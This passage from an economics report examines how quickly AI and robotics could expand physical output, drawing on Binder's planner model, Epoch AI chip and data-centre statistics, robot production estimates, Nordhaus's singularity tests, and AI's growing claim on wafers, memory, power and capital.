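The model's uniform half-year lag is too short for leading-edge fabs, whose effective lag is nearer two years, and too long for much ordinary equipment. Because the model has only 71 sectors, its average for all electronics could also hide a shortage of advanced chips. It is therefore more reliable for energy and metals than for chips. In one respect the model overstates delays, because it starts with no projects under way, whereas a real economy would already have power plants and fabs under construction.

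### Scrapping old capital and converting it

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, and a fast-growing economy would have no use for much of it. Binder tests whether the planner could grow faster by scrapping some of these assets and reusing the parts. In this version of the model, demolishing a building or machine returns a fraction of the construction, machinery and electronics that went into it. Scrapping brings forward the growth of energy output by a few months at most, even when the fraction returned is unrealistically high.

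Scrapping helps so little because people are still using most of the capital. The planner cannot demolish a hospital without reducing the care that households receive. Most of the excess capital in a fast-growing economy would be in forms such as housing, which contains little that a steel mill or power plant needs. Letting households delay buying cars and other durable goods also makes almost no difference, since these are less than 2% of consumption.

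Forethought expects existing capital to help more. In its note on the industrial explosion, it argues that owners would switch existing factories to making robots, so the first robots would not have to wait for new factories. By the time new factories were needed, better robots would have made them cheaper to build.

These views are compatible, because converting a factory keeps its building, power supply and much of its equipment in place. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, while a new factory in a Western country usually takes two years or more. Conversion could therefore bring forward the first large wave of robots by about a year. It would do much less to increase energy output, because car plants can't be converted into power stations.

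### AI-directed human workers

AI may be able to do most office work before robots are ready. For this period, Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage of growth in which AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them as they work. The system could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and it could coordinate large projects by changing plans as soon as something went wrong.

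Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, and the forum version of their note, also by Forethought, says it could happen within a few years. They multiply three gains:

- Better individual work might double output. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as an average one.
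- Better management might triple it. Firms two standard deviations above average in productivity produce 1.7 to 3.7 times as much from their inputs as average firms.
- More workers might double it again, as people whose office jobs AI has taken over move into manual work.

The product is 12, which they round down to 10. They present this as a rough guess and expect the speed to depend on regulation and how well people adapt.

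A tenfold gain is probably too high an estimate, because the gains overlap and the calculation leaves out equipment. A highly productive firm may be ahead partly because it has better workers, which the first gain already counts. It may also have better machines, which AI advice cannot immediately supply. Doubling the number of workers also does not double output if they have the same machines. A factory that runs 80 hours a week can only about double its hours, so to reach a tenfold gain, each machine would have to produce nearly five times as much per hour. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much labour raises output only 1.8-fold until the economy builds more machines.

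Even a much smaller gain would help to build the first robot factories. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first and bring idle factories back into use. He thinks more people might move into factory work while the boom lasted. But by the seeding formula, doubling the resources put into an automated sector brings its later milestones forward by only about one doubling time. This stage would therefore affect when rapid growth starts much more than how fast the growth becomes.

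### How fast manufacturers could make robots

In Binder's model, the number of robots rises from almost none to 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth, if factories run around the clock. Denain and Rivière, at Epoch AI, provide a useful check because they start from the supply of factories and components rather than from input-output tables. They assume people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots.

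They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They do not trust this trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want robots for research or publicity. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that manufacturers could build hundreds of thousands of humanoids with existing supply chains, but that even the most successful companies had put only a handful to work in carefully controlled trials.

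Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create almost unlimited demand. During the Second World War, annual growth in American production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold for fighter planes and from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold for tanks. Similar increases in growth would let production of robotic arms, drones and other established types of robot double every 10 to 16 months.

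For humanoids, the scarcest parts are precision *reducers*, gears that turn the fast, weak rotation of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one important type, each year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six, so current supply would be enough for 500,000 robots a year if no other product used them. Most other components are far more plentiful. Making reducers doesn't require a cleanroom, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

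They think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them.

These are yearly production rates, while Binder's figure is the number of robots in existence. Suppose production starts at 200,000 a year when demand surges, rises steadily to between 5 and 15 million after three years, and doubles in the fourth. The world would have about 12 to 32 million humanoids by the end of the fourth year, which is consistent with Binder's 20 million. At the rates that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, it would have only 4 to 7 million.

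The comparison makes Binder's model look somewhat better than it should, because he describes only the American economy, while Denain and Rivière describe the whole world. They expect new factories to take 6 to 9 months in China but more than two years in most Western countries, so the United States might have few of the early robots unless it could import them. Their study also provides no check on chips or power plants. Robots are a small part of the capital in Binder's fast-growing economy, and he expects energy and raw materials to limit its growth more than robots do.

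### Planners, investors and households

Binder's planner knows that full automation has arrived and orders machine tools and power plants years before other industries need them. Real investors have to guess future demand, as ASML does when it decides how much to expand. High prices for scarce machines would lead investors to much the same industries as the planner, but probably later and with more mistakes. Since the planner finds the fastest path the model allows, Binder's dates are better read as the earliest possible with today's methods than as a forecast.

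Investors could also lose confidence halfway through the build-out. In a model by MIT economist Ricardo Caballero, optimistic valuations finance an investment boom. If investors correct their beliefs after enough capital has been installed, prices fall, but the economy keeps the machines and reaches a state with much more capital. If investors correct their beliefs too soon, the transition fails. A government could prevent this by paying for the build-out, as governments did for wartime factories.

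Assuming immediate full automation makes the transition easier because the planner never has to wait for a robot that can do some remaining job. But it also means the economy starts with the industries of 2017, which makes the transition harder, since a real economy would probably have built many robots, data centres and power plants before full automation arrived. Binder mentions both the slow start and this earlier preparation but does not estimate which matters more.

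Investors might also have less reason to hurry with the first robots than with his $30,000 machines. Jones and Tonetti argue that moving a task from people to machines raises productivity only afterwards, as the machines improve faster than people do. In the industries they study, the difference is at least 3 percentage points a year. If robots at first cost almost as much as the workers they replaced, the investment boom might build up over several years.

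Protecting consumption slows the transition because it keeps factories making consumer goods, whereas a government at war can ration cars and clothing to free factories for other work. But holding consumption at today's level for years would be hard. In the version with no build lags and no growth in consumption, the economy invests more than 60% of its output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth, while households consume no more than before. Letting consumption rise after the first year can lengthen the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about 3.2. The planner cannot let it rise immediately, because some industries already use all their spare output to supply households and have to build new capacity first.

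## What past growth in computing power was made of

Binder's planner expands the economy by building more machines of kinds that already exist. Computing power has grown partly in this way and partly because new chips do more than old ones. If *N* is the number of chips in use and *q* is the number of operations each performs per second, the stock of computing hardware is

*H* = *Nq*.

Suppose a company starts the year with 100 chips and ends it with 160, and its average chip becomes 1.6 times as fast. Its computing power grows 2.56-fold. Because the two gains multiply, logarithms give the share due to each. The share due to more chips is ln 1.6 divided by ln 2.56, or half.

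Only growth in *N* counts as reproducing capital, because it requires making the 60 extra chips, along with their servers and power supplies. Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, so it leaves out growth in *q*. If chips stopped improving in the example, computing power would grow 1.6-fold a year and its doubling time would lengthen from 9 months to 18.

Better chips can still substitute for more chips. Doubling *q* adds as much skilled AI labour as doubling *N*, without requiring extra fabs. Most of the growth in Hanson's early model comes from better chips. But faster chips do not supply more ore or robot arms. Increases in *q* also depend on engineers continuing to find improvements, whereas an economy can keep copying a known design as long as it has the inputs.

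Government statistics are a poor guide to this split, because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. A computer twice as fast can count as nearly two computers, so measured investment can rise even when the number of machines does not. Counts of wafers, chips and watts are more useful.

### Computing before the AI boom

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of calculation back to when people did it by hand. He estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, with a sharp acceleration around the Second World War. His estimates measure *q*, or more exactly how much computing a given cost buys, but not how many computers there were.

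In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that the total computing capacity of the world's general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year from 1986 to 2007.

The area of silicon that chipmakers use grew far more slowly than computing capacity. The trade association SEMI put shipments of silicon wafers at about 5.6 billion square inches in 2000 and 8.7 billion in 2007, an increase of 6.6% a year. If that pace is typical of the whole period from 1986, silicon area accounts for about 14% of the growth in computing capacity (ln 1.066 divided by ln 1.58). Most of the rest came from fitting more and faster circuits onto each square inch. The comparison is rough, because wafers also go into memory, cars and household goods, but even if area had grown twice as fast, it would account for less than a third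 of the total.

Silicon area has grown even more slowly since then. Shipments peaked at 14.7 billion square inches in 2022 and fell to 12.3 billion in 2024, so they grew by an average of only 3.4% a year from 2000 to 2024. Over the same period, annual sales of chipmaking equipment rose from $47.7 billion to $117 billion, according to SEMI, or 3.8% a year before inflation and little more than 1% after it. These averages are somewhat low because 2000 was the peak of a boom. Equipment orders have risen sharply in 2026, as the plans of ASML and TSMC show, but most of those machines have yet to make any chips.

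For decades, the world's computing power grew far faster than the physical size of the chip industry, which expanded at an ordinary industrial pace. This is strong evidence of technical progress, but very weak evidence that the industry can double its own factories quickly.

### Sales and stocks of AI chips

AI computing has grown faster, though estimates of its growth cover different periods. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it estimated 2.5-fold growth a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips. The estimates are compatible because the January one averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed.

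Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant. It could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

Like the October figure, the January one measures quarterly sales, although Epoch AI presented it as growth in total capacity. Total capacity can grow faster or slower than sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and that this total tripled during 2025, while sales that year were 2.7 times those in 2024.

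The next table shows what these figures imply. The rows for 2026 and 2027 assume that sales grow 2.5-fold a year and that nobody retires any chips.

| Year | Added (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at end of year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |

The growth of the stock falls from 3.9-fold to 2.6-fold even though sales grow at almost the same pace throughout. The early figures are high because the stock was so small in 2023 that one good year of sales could multiply it. The slower pace is consistent with a longer series, in which the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

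Chips also take time to install after they are sold. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, only 12 million were. Because the stock triples every year, even a short delay leaves a large part of it idle.

### Five hundred supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-documented breakdown of growth in computing power into more chips and better chips. The researchers used company announcements, public rankings and web searches to collect data on 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating.

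The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips in them and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of about 0.47 per year. Multiplying the two 1.6-fold increases gives 2.56, which matches the total apart from rounding. More chips therefore account for about half of the growth, as in the example of the company with 100 chips.

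Two individual machines show the same split. In January 2019, the leading system was Summit, at a US government laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. In March 2025, it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000. Colossus was more than 50 times as powerful but had only 7.2 times as many chips, so each chip did at least seven times as much. Computing power grew only about 1.9-fold a year between the two machines, but Summit was unusually large for its time, so a trend through many systems is more reliable.

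The half-and-half split depends on measuring physical expansion by the number of chips. Pilz and colleagues also found that the power needs of leading systems about doubled each year, while their computing per watt rose only 1.34-fold. Measured by power, roughly 70% of the growth came from physical expansion. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year, which gives a similar share. New chips perform much better partly because they are bigger, draw more power and cost more.

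They project that if the trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will be about 100 times as powerful as Colossus was in March 2025, with 2 million chips and a 9-gigawatt power supply. Matching that performance with 2025 chips would take 20 million chips and about 30 gigawatts. Better chip design would therefore reduce the number of chips needed by nine-tenths, but the power by only about two-thirds. The system would still require a great deal of new physical capital, since 9 gigawatts is as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

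### Why the leading systems may mislead

The largest supercomputers can grow faster than the world's production of chips, because owners can put a larger share of the chips in one place. Colossus, the largest known system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, about a sixth of the number Nvidia sold that quarter, by Epoch AI's estimates. A company could have built a system several times larger without any increase in chip production.

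The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, while worldwide sales have grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months. More electrical power therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in computing power (seven divided by ten), close to the figure for the earlier supercomputers.

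Leading systems also use better chips than average. Performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year in the top systems, compared with 1.38-fold for AI chips in general at the same numerical precision. Looking only at the top systems can therefore exaggerate how quickly the typical chip improves.

The dataset also covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, by Pilz and colleagues' estimate. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it covers governments better than companies because governments publish more. These gaps affect estimates of the world total more than the trend among the largest machines, which are hard to hide.

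### Splitting worldwide sales

For a broader check, we can use Epoch AI's sales data, which list how many chips of each type Nvidia and Google bought or sold each quarter, along with each type's computing power, rated power draw and price. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, the total computing power of these chips grew eightfold, or 2.84-fold a year. The table splits that growth in four ways.

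| Measure of quantity | Growth in quantity per year | Growth in computing per unit per year | Share of growth due to quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.66-fold | 1.71-fold | 48% |
| Number of large processor dies | 2.02-fold | 1.40-fold | 68% |
| Dollars spent on chips | 2.08-fold | 1.36-fold | 70% |
| Rated power draw | 2.25-fold | 1.26-fold | 78% |

Counting chips gives almost the same split as in the supercomputer study, but the chips themselves changed during these two years. Nvidia's H100 has one large *die*, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, while the B200 and B300 each join two. Counting each of the newer chips as two raises quantity's share of the growth from about half to about two thirds. Dies are the better unit for an economy that has to make its own silicon, because a package with two dies uses about twice as much of a fab's output.

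Dollars are a less dependable measure. Google's TPU v6e is slightly less powerful than an H100, but Epoch AI estimates that it supplies 5.8 times as much computing per dollar. Much of the difference is because Google designs the chip for itself, while H100 buyers also pay for Nvidia's large profit. If Google's chips gain market share, computing per dollar rises without any improvement in the chips themselves.

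The number of chips can matter even more over short periods. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and the computing power it shipped doubled. The increase in the number of chips accounts for about 72% of that growth. One quarter of data from one supplier can't establish a trend, but it shows that chip numbers can still rise quickly.

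The share of growth explained by the number of chips also depends on how performance is measured. An H100-equivalent counts a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations, a low-precision form of arithmetic common in AI, but real work also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity by this measure had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. If the number of chips had grown 1.66-fold, as in the earlier period, it would explain 53% of the growth in peak operations but only 33% of the growth in capacity for agents.

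Growth in AI computing has therefore depended much more on making more chips than growth in computing did before 2007. However, chipmaking capacity has grown more slowly than the number of AI chips. SEMI expects capacity for the most advanced chips to grow 14% a year, which would explain only about a seventh of a 2.5-fold yearly increase in sales of AI computing power. Better chips explain another part, and the rest comes from AI's rising share of existing capacity.

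### Nordhaus's tests for runaway growth

Cheap computing could in principle speed up the whole economy. Nordhaus examined this possibility in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He used "singularity" to mean a point after which growth rises rapidly because improvements in information technology and AI cascade through the economy.

The argument requires an elasticity of substitution above 1 between labour and information capital (computers and software). The economy then increasingly grows at the pace of its fastest-improving input. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates and capital takes a rising share of income, even though the pace of innovation doesn't change.

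Such a transition can be very slow. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income rises in proportion to effective capital per worker raised to the power 0.2. If effective capital grows at 0.10 per year, the ratio grows at only 0.02 per year, and capital's share would take about 104 years to rise from a third of income to 80%. If effective capital grew at 0.92 per year, as fast as sales of AI computing power do now, it would take about 11 years. The timing therefore depends heavily on the speed of the technology, although the total stock of capital is growing nowhere near that fast, because AI chips are a small part of it.

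Nordhaus derived six predictions from his model and compared them with economic data. Four got the direction of change wrong, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. The other two, about capital's share of income and the importance of information technology within capital, got the direction right, but those trends would have needed a century or more to transform the economy.

Later data exist for three of the six predictions. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows them alongside nine other indicators for the United States.

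| Nordhaus's prediction | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Not tracked, because estimates are unreliable |
| Productivity growth rises | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Still rising |
| Capital grows relative to output | Not tracked, because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share of capital rises | Rising |
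| Productivity growth missing from official accounts rises | Not tracked, for lack of regular data |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation, so the newer figures don't overturn Nordhaus's conclusion. It had a good reason to drop the ratio of capital to output from the original test. An economy that no longer had to wait for workers could get more output from each machine, so the ratio might fall just as growth accelerated.

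The lab rates the evidence from capital's share as "strong", but capital's share has only kept rising as it did before the AI boom. It can still earn the top rating because the lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, not with a projection of its earlier trend.

Productivity is more contested. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies had begun to benefit from earlier spending on AI. The think tank CSIS disagrees in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, which puts the growth of output per hour at about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both labour and capital, grew by 0.07% after CSIS adjusted for companies using their existing workers and equipment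 more intensively.

The low figure is strong evidence against the claim that AI has already made the economy more efficient. It is weaker evidence against self-reproduction, because an economy that copies its machines with unchanged methods can grow quickly without any gain in total factor productivity. Output growth would be better evidence, and it remains around its historical average, but even output growth would respond late. A sector that makes 1% of output and doubles every year adds only about one percentage point to growth in its first year, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

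One of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's newer indicators is more relevant to whether production can do without people. The lab traces each dollar spent on a product through the supply chain and calculates how much becomes income for capital and how much becomes pay for workers. If machines did all the work at every stage, capital would receive the whole dollar. The lab finds that capital's share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, and that the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Higher profits could raise capital's share without any jobs being automated, so a future increase wouldn't necessarily mean that machines had replaced workers. The lack of any increase is easier to interpret, and suggests that electronics production depends on paid labour about as much as it did before the AI boom.

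## How much of the AI build-out draws on other industries

The number of AI chips has grown faster than chipmaking capacity partly because chipmakers gave AI a larger share of that capacity, leaving less for phones, computers and other products. This source of growth must eventually end because AI's share cannot exceed 100%.

### Capacity, share and performance

Let *C* be the number of wafers that fabs process in a year, *s* the share that becomes AI chips, and *p* the computing power of the AI chips from one wafer. The computing power that the chip industry adds to AI each year is then

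*Q* = *C* × *s* × *p*.

Suppose AI's share of wafer capacity doubles each year, rising from 10% to 80% over three years, while total capacity grows by 20% a year. AI's supply of wafers then grows 2.4-fold a year (2 × 1.2). Once the share stops rising, the supply grows only 1.2-fold a year, even though the fabs are expanding as fast as before.

| Year | All wafers | AI's share | AI's wafers | Everyone else's wafers |
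|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 24 | 96 |
| 2 | 144 | 40% | 58 | 86 |
| 3 | 173 | 80% | 138 | 35 |
| 4 | 207 | 80% | 166 | 41 |

By the third year, AI has almost 14 times as many wafers as at the start. Its rising share of wafers would have given it eight times as many without any new fabs. Better chips would soften the slowdown in the fourth year. If the chips from each wafer also became 1.4 times as powerful every year, AI computing would grow 3.4-fold a year for the first three years and 1.7-fold a year afterwards.

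In the first year, other industries get more wafers than before, because the new capacity exceeds what AI takes. In the third year, they lose 60% of their supply. A lack of shortages in those industries is therefore weak evidence that AI is growing through new capacity.

### Advanced wafers

In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers, or about 400,000 out of a total supply that Epoch AI puts at 3.2 to 3.5 million. Epoch AI counts 3- to 5-nanometre processes as advanced (the numbers refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller ones are newer). Because their share was so small, the four companies could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new fabs. Epoch AI therefore thinks logic was less of a constraint at the time than packaging or memory.

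*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, projected that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The 60% can't be compared with Epoch AI's 12% to measure a year's growth, because Epoch AI's figure covers several processes and counts only the AI chips of four designers, while the SemiAnalysis figure covers one process and also counts the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers. Most new AI chips are also moving to 3 nanometres from older processes, which raises AI's share of 3-nanometre output and frees some capacity on the older processes.

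TSMC's 3-nanometre production had reached 175,000 wafers a month by June, according to *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026). At that pace, TSMC would make 2.1 million a year, and AI's 60% share would be about 1.3 million. If the supply of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers rose by 14%, to 3.8 million, AI's 3-nanometre wafers would make up about a third of it. This is still far more than 12%, though part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of chip. This rough estimate assumes June's pace for the whole year and leaves out AI chips that TSMC still makes on older lines.

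More recent reports suggest that AI's share is still rising but that phone makers remain substantial customers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue and smartphones 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Phone-chip revenue rose 10% from the previous quarter, although higher prices may account for some of that. Many phone makers are also moving to the 2-nanometre process, so a customer that leaves the 3-nanometre lines does not necessarily go without chips.

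TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in October that the company is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to 3 nanometres (NOWnews, *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, 2026). This provides more of the wafers needed for AI chips without a new fab. Chiam and colleagues expect a shortage of cleanroom space to limit new capacity for two years, during which one customer can get more capacity only if another gets less. They calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers planned for phones in 2026 would make about 700,000 extra Nvidia Rubin processors, if enough memory and packaging were also available.

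### Packaging capacity that AI already filled

Advanced packaging is the best evidence against the idea that AI has grown mainly by taking capacity from other industries. By late 2024, the four designers already used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, so they had almost no share left to gain. Epoch AI's two estimates of their share in 2025, over 90% and 80% to 85%, differ on how far it fell, but neither shows a rise.

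Yet CoWoS capacity grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. An increase from 15,000 to 70,000 over those two years is 2.2-fold growth a year, or a continuous rate of 0.77 per year. Shivam's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* cites industry estimates of more than 106,000 in 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. The growth through 2025 came from new production lines, and its rate is within the range that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy.

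The packaging lines got their tools from equipment makers, however, and the share identity applies there too. The supply of packaging tools depends on equipment makers' total output and the share of it that goes to packaging. CoWoS was a small business in 2023, so equipment makers could supply several times as many tools for it without expanding their own factories nearly as fast. World sales of chipmaking equipment grew by only 3.8% a year between 2000 and 2024, so the tools probably came largely from equipment makers changing what they produced and for whom. Shivam reports that delivery times for some equipment have lengthened from 3–6 months to as much as 8, which suggests that this is getting harder.

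Existing companies also supplied some of the additional packaging. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's customers can send work to specialists such as ASE and Amkor, and that Google and Amazon have begun to use a rival technique from Intel. The workers who built and staffed the new lines came from the ordinary labour market.

The growth of packaging is good evidence that one stage of chipmaking can more than double each year if the rest of the economy supplies its tools, buildings and workers. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if all the suppliers had to double at the same time.

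### Memory taken from phones and PCs

AI's share of high-bandwidth memory is also above 90%, but manufacturers have a large reserve of capacity for making more. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips of *DRAM*, the working memory in every phone and computer, so manufacturers can increase production by using wafers that would have become ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues report that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio is approaching four. Their figures imply that it makes up only about 9% of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026, which would take between 22% and 28% of DRAM wafers at those ratios.

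AI servers also need ordinary DRAM and flash storage. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and multiyear contracts now tie up about half of memory makers' available capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027, and shipments to fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027. PC shipments would fall to 227 million, the lowest since 2005. Buyers of cheap phones would lose the most, with shipments of phones under $200 falling from 533 million to about 180 million.

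The size of the decline is uncertain. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) notes that Counterpoint, another research firm, expects phone shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half the 12.6% that IDC forecasts. But the forecasters agree that phones are losing memory to servers, as we would expect late in the process of absorption.

IDC's figures amount to a fall of about a quarter in both phones and PCs over two years. Chiam and colleagues had already calculated that a cut of that size would free memory equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026, or nearly 80% of that year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. The freed capacity would produce less high-bandwidth memory than that, because it needs more wafers per bit. The actual gain is likely to be smaller, because most of the missing phones are cheap ones with little memory. Few of these cheap phones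 would have used 3-nanometre processors, so the fall also frees fewer advanced wafers than one would expect from the number of phones.

AI companies cannot repeat this gain many times. Even halving consumer shipments would cut total DRAM demand by only 14%, while Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra will carry about four times as much high-bandwidth memory as Rubin. Manufacturers also have less reason to switch more wafers to high-bandwidth memory, because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that its profit margins now match or exceed those of high-bandwidth memory under existing contracts. AI companies would therefore have to pay more for each further increase in their share.

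IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and thinks manufacturers will offer the new capacity that opens that year to AI and server customers first. Some cloud companies have secured memory through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026). From 2028, then, more of the growth in AI's memory supply may come from new factories rather than from memory diverted from phones.

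### Electricity and construction workers

AI still uses little of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres of all kinds would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Data centres use about 1.5% of that amount now and would use about 3% of it by 2030.

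Local power supply can still limit construction, because a data centre in Virginia cannot use spare power in Brazil. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can now supply, and the IEA does not expect developers to build all of them. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as a data centre. Some developers generate power on site with jet engines, but the blades for these engines are also scarce.

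The IEA has not yet found a clear link between data-centre growth and electricity prices. Unlike the memory market, the power system may so far have had enough spare capacity, or have expanded enough, to serve AI without taking much from other users. That spare capacity would not last through many doublings of AI demand. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites whose capacity grew about tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts. If that capacity doubled every year and ran constantly, in less than eight years it would use as much electricity as the whole world generates now.

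The AI build-out depends entirely on the wider economy for construction workers, because the AI sector does not produce any. The electricians and pipefitters who build a data centre either come from other work or have to be trained. When they finish one, they can build another, so a fixed workforce can add the same amount of capacity every year. To double the yearly additions, developers need either twice as many workers or faster methods.

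Few statistics show how many workers have moved from other industries, because construction figures record what a building costs, not where its builders worked before. But companies do compete for firms that have crews and sites. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic works through several developers for its American data centres, partly because each already controls scarce power connections, permits and construction capacity. This lets the sites go up in parallel, but it draws on capacity the developers had built up before.

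### Who pays

The largest buyers of AI hardware are the *hyperscalers*, companies such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle that run enormous data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending at $97 billion in 2020, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, have a combined annualised revenue of less than a tenth of the 2026 figure. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's passed $47 billion by May 2026 and OpenAI's passed $25 billion by February.

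This comparison understates AI's ability to fund itself. Hyperscalers also earn money from other AI customers and from using AI to improve advertising, and some of their spending is unrelated to AI. Most of what they buy lasts several years. If it lasted five, the 2026 purchases would depreciate by about $155 billion a year, roughly twice the two developers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue had also grown more than fivefold in five months, so the gap could narrow quickly. But for now, AI depends on money from elsewhere to expand at this speed.

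Until recently, the hyperscalers covered most of the difference with profits from advertising, software and other established businesses. Epoch AI finds that their capital spending has grown by about 70% a year and the cash from their operations by about 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March, according to The Next Web (2026).

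Hyperscalers have turned to outside investors. They issued $121 billion of American corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years, according to Bank of America figures cited in Scenarica's *The Crossover* (2026). Alphabet has also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

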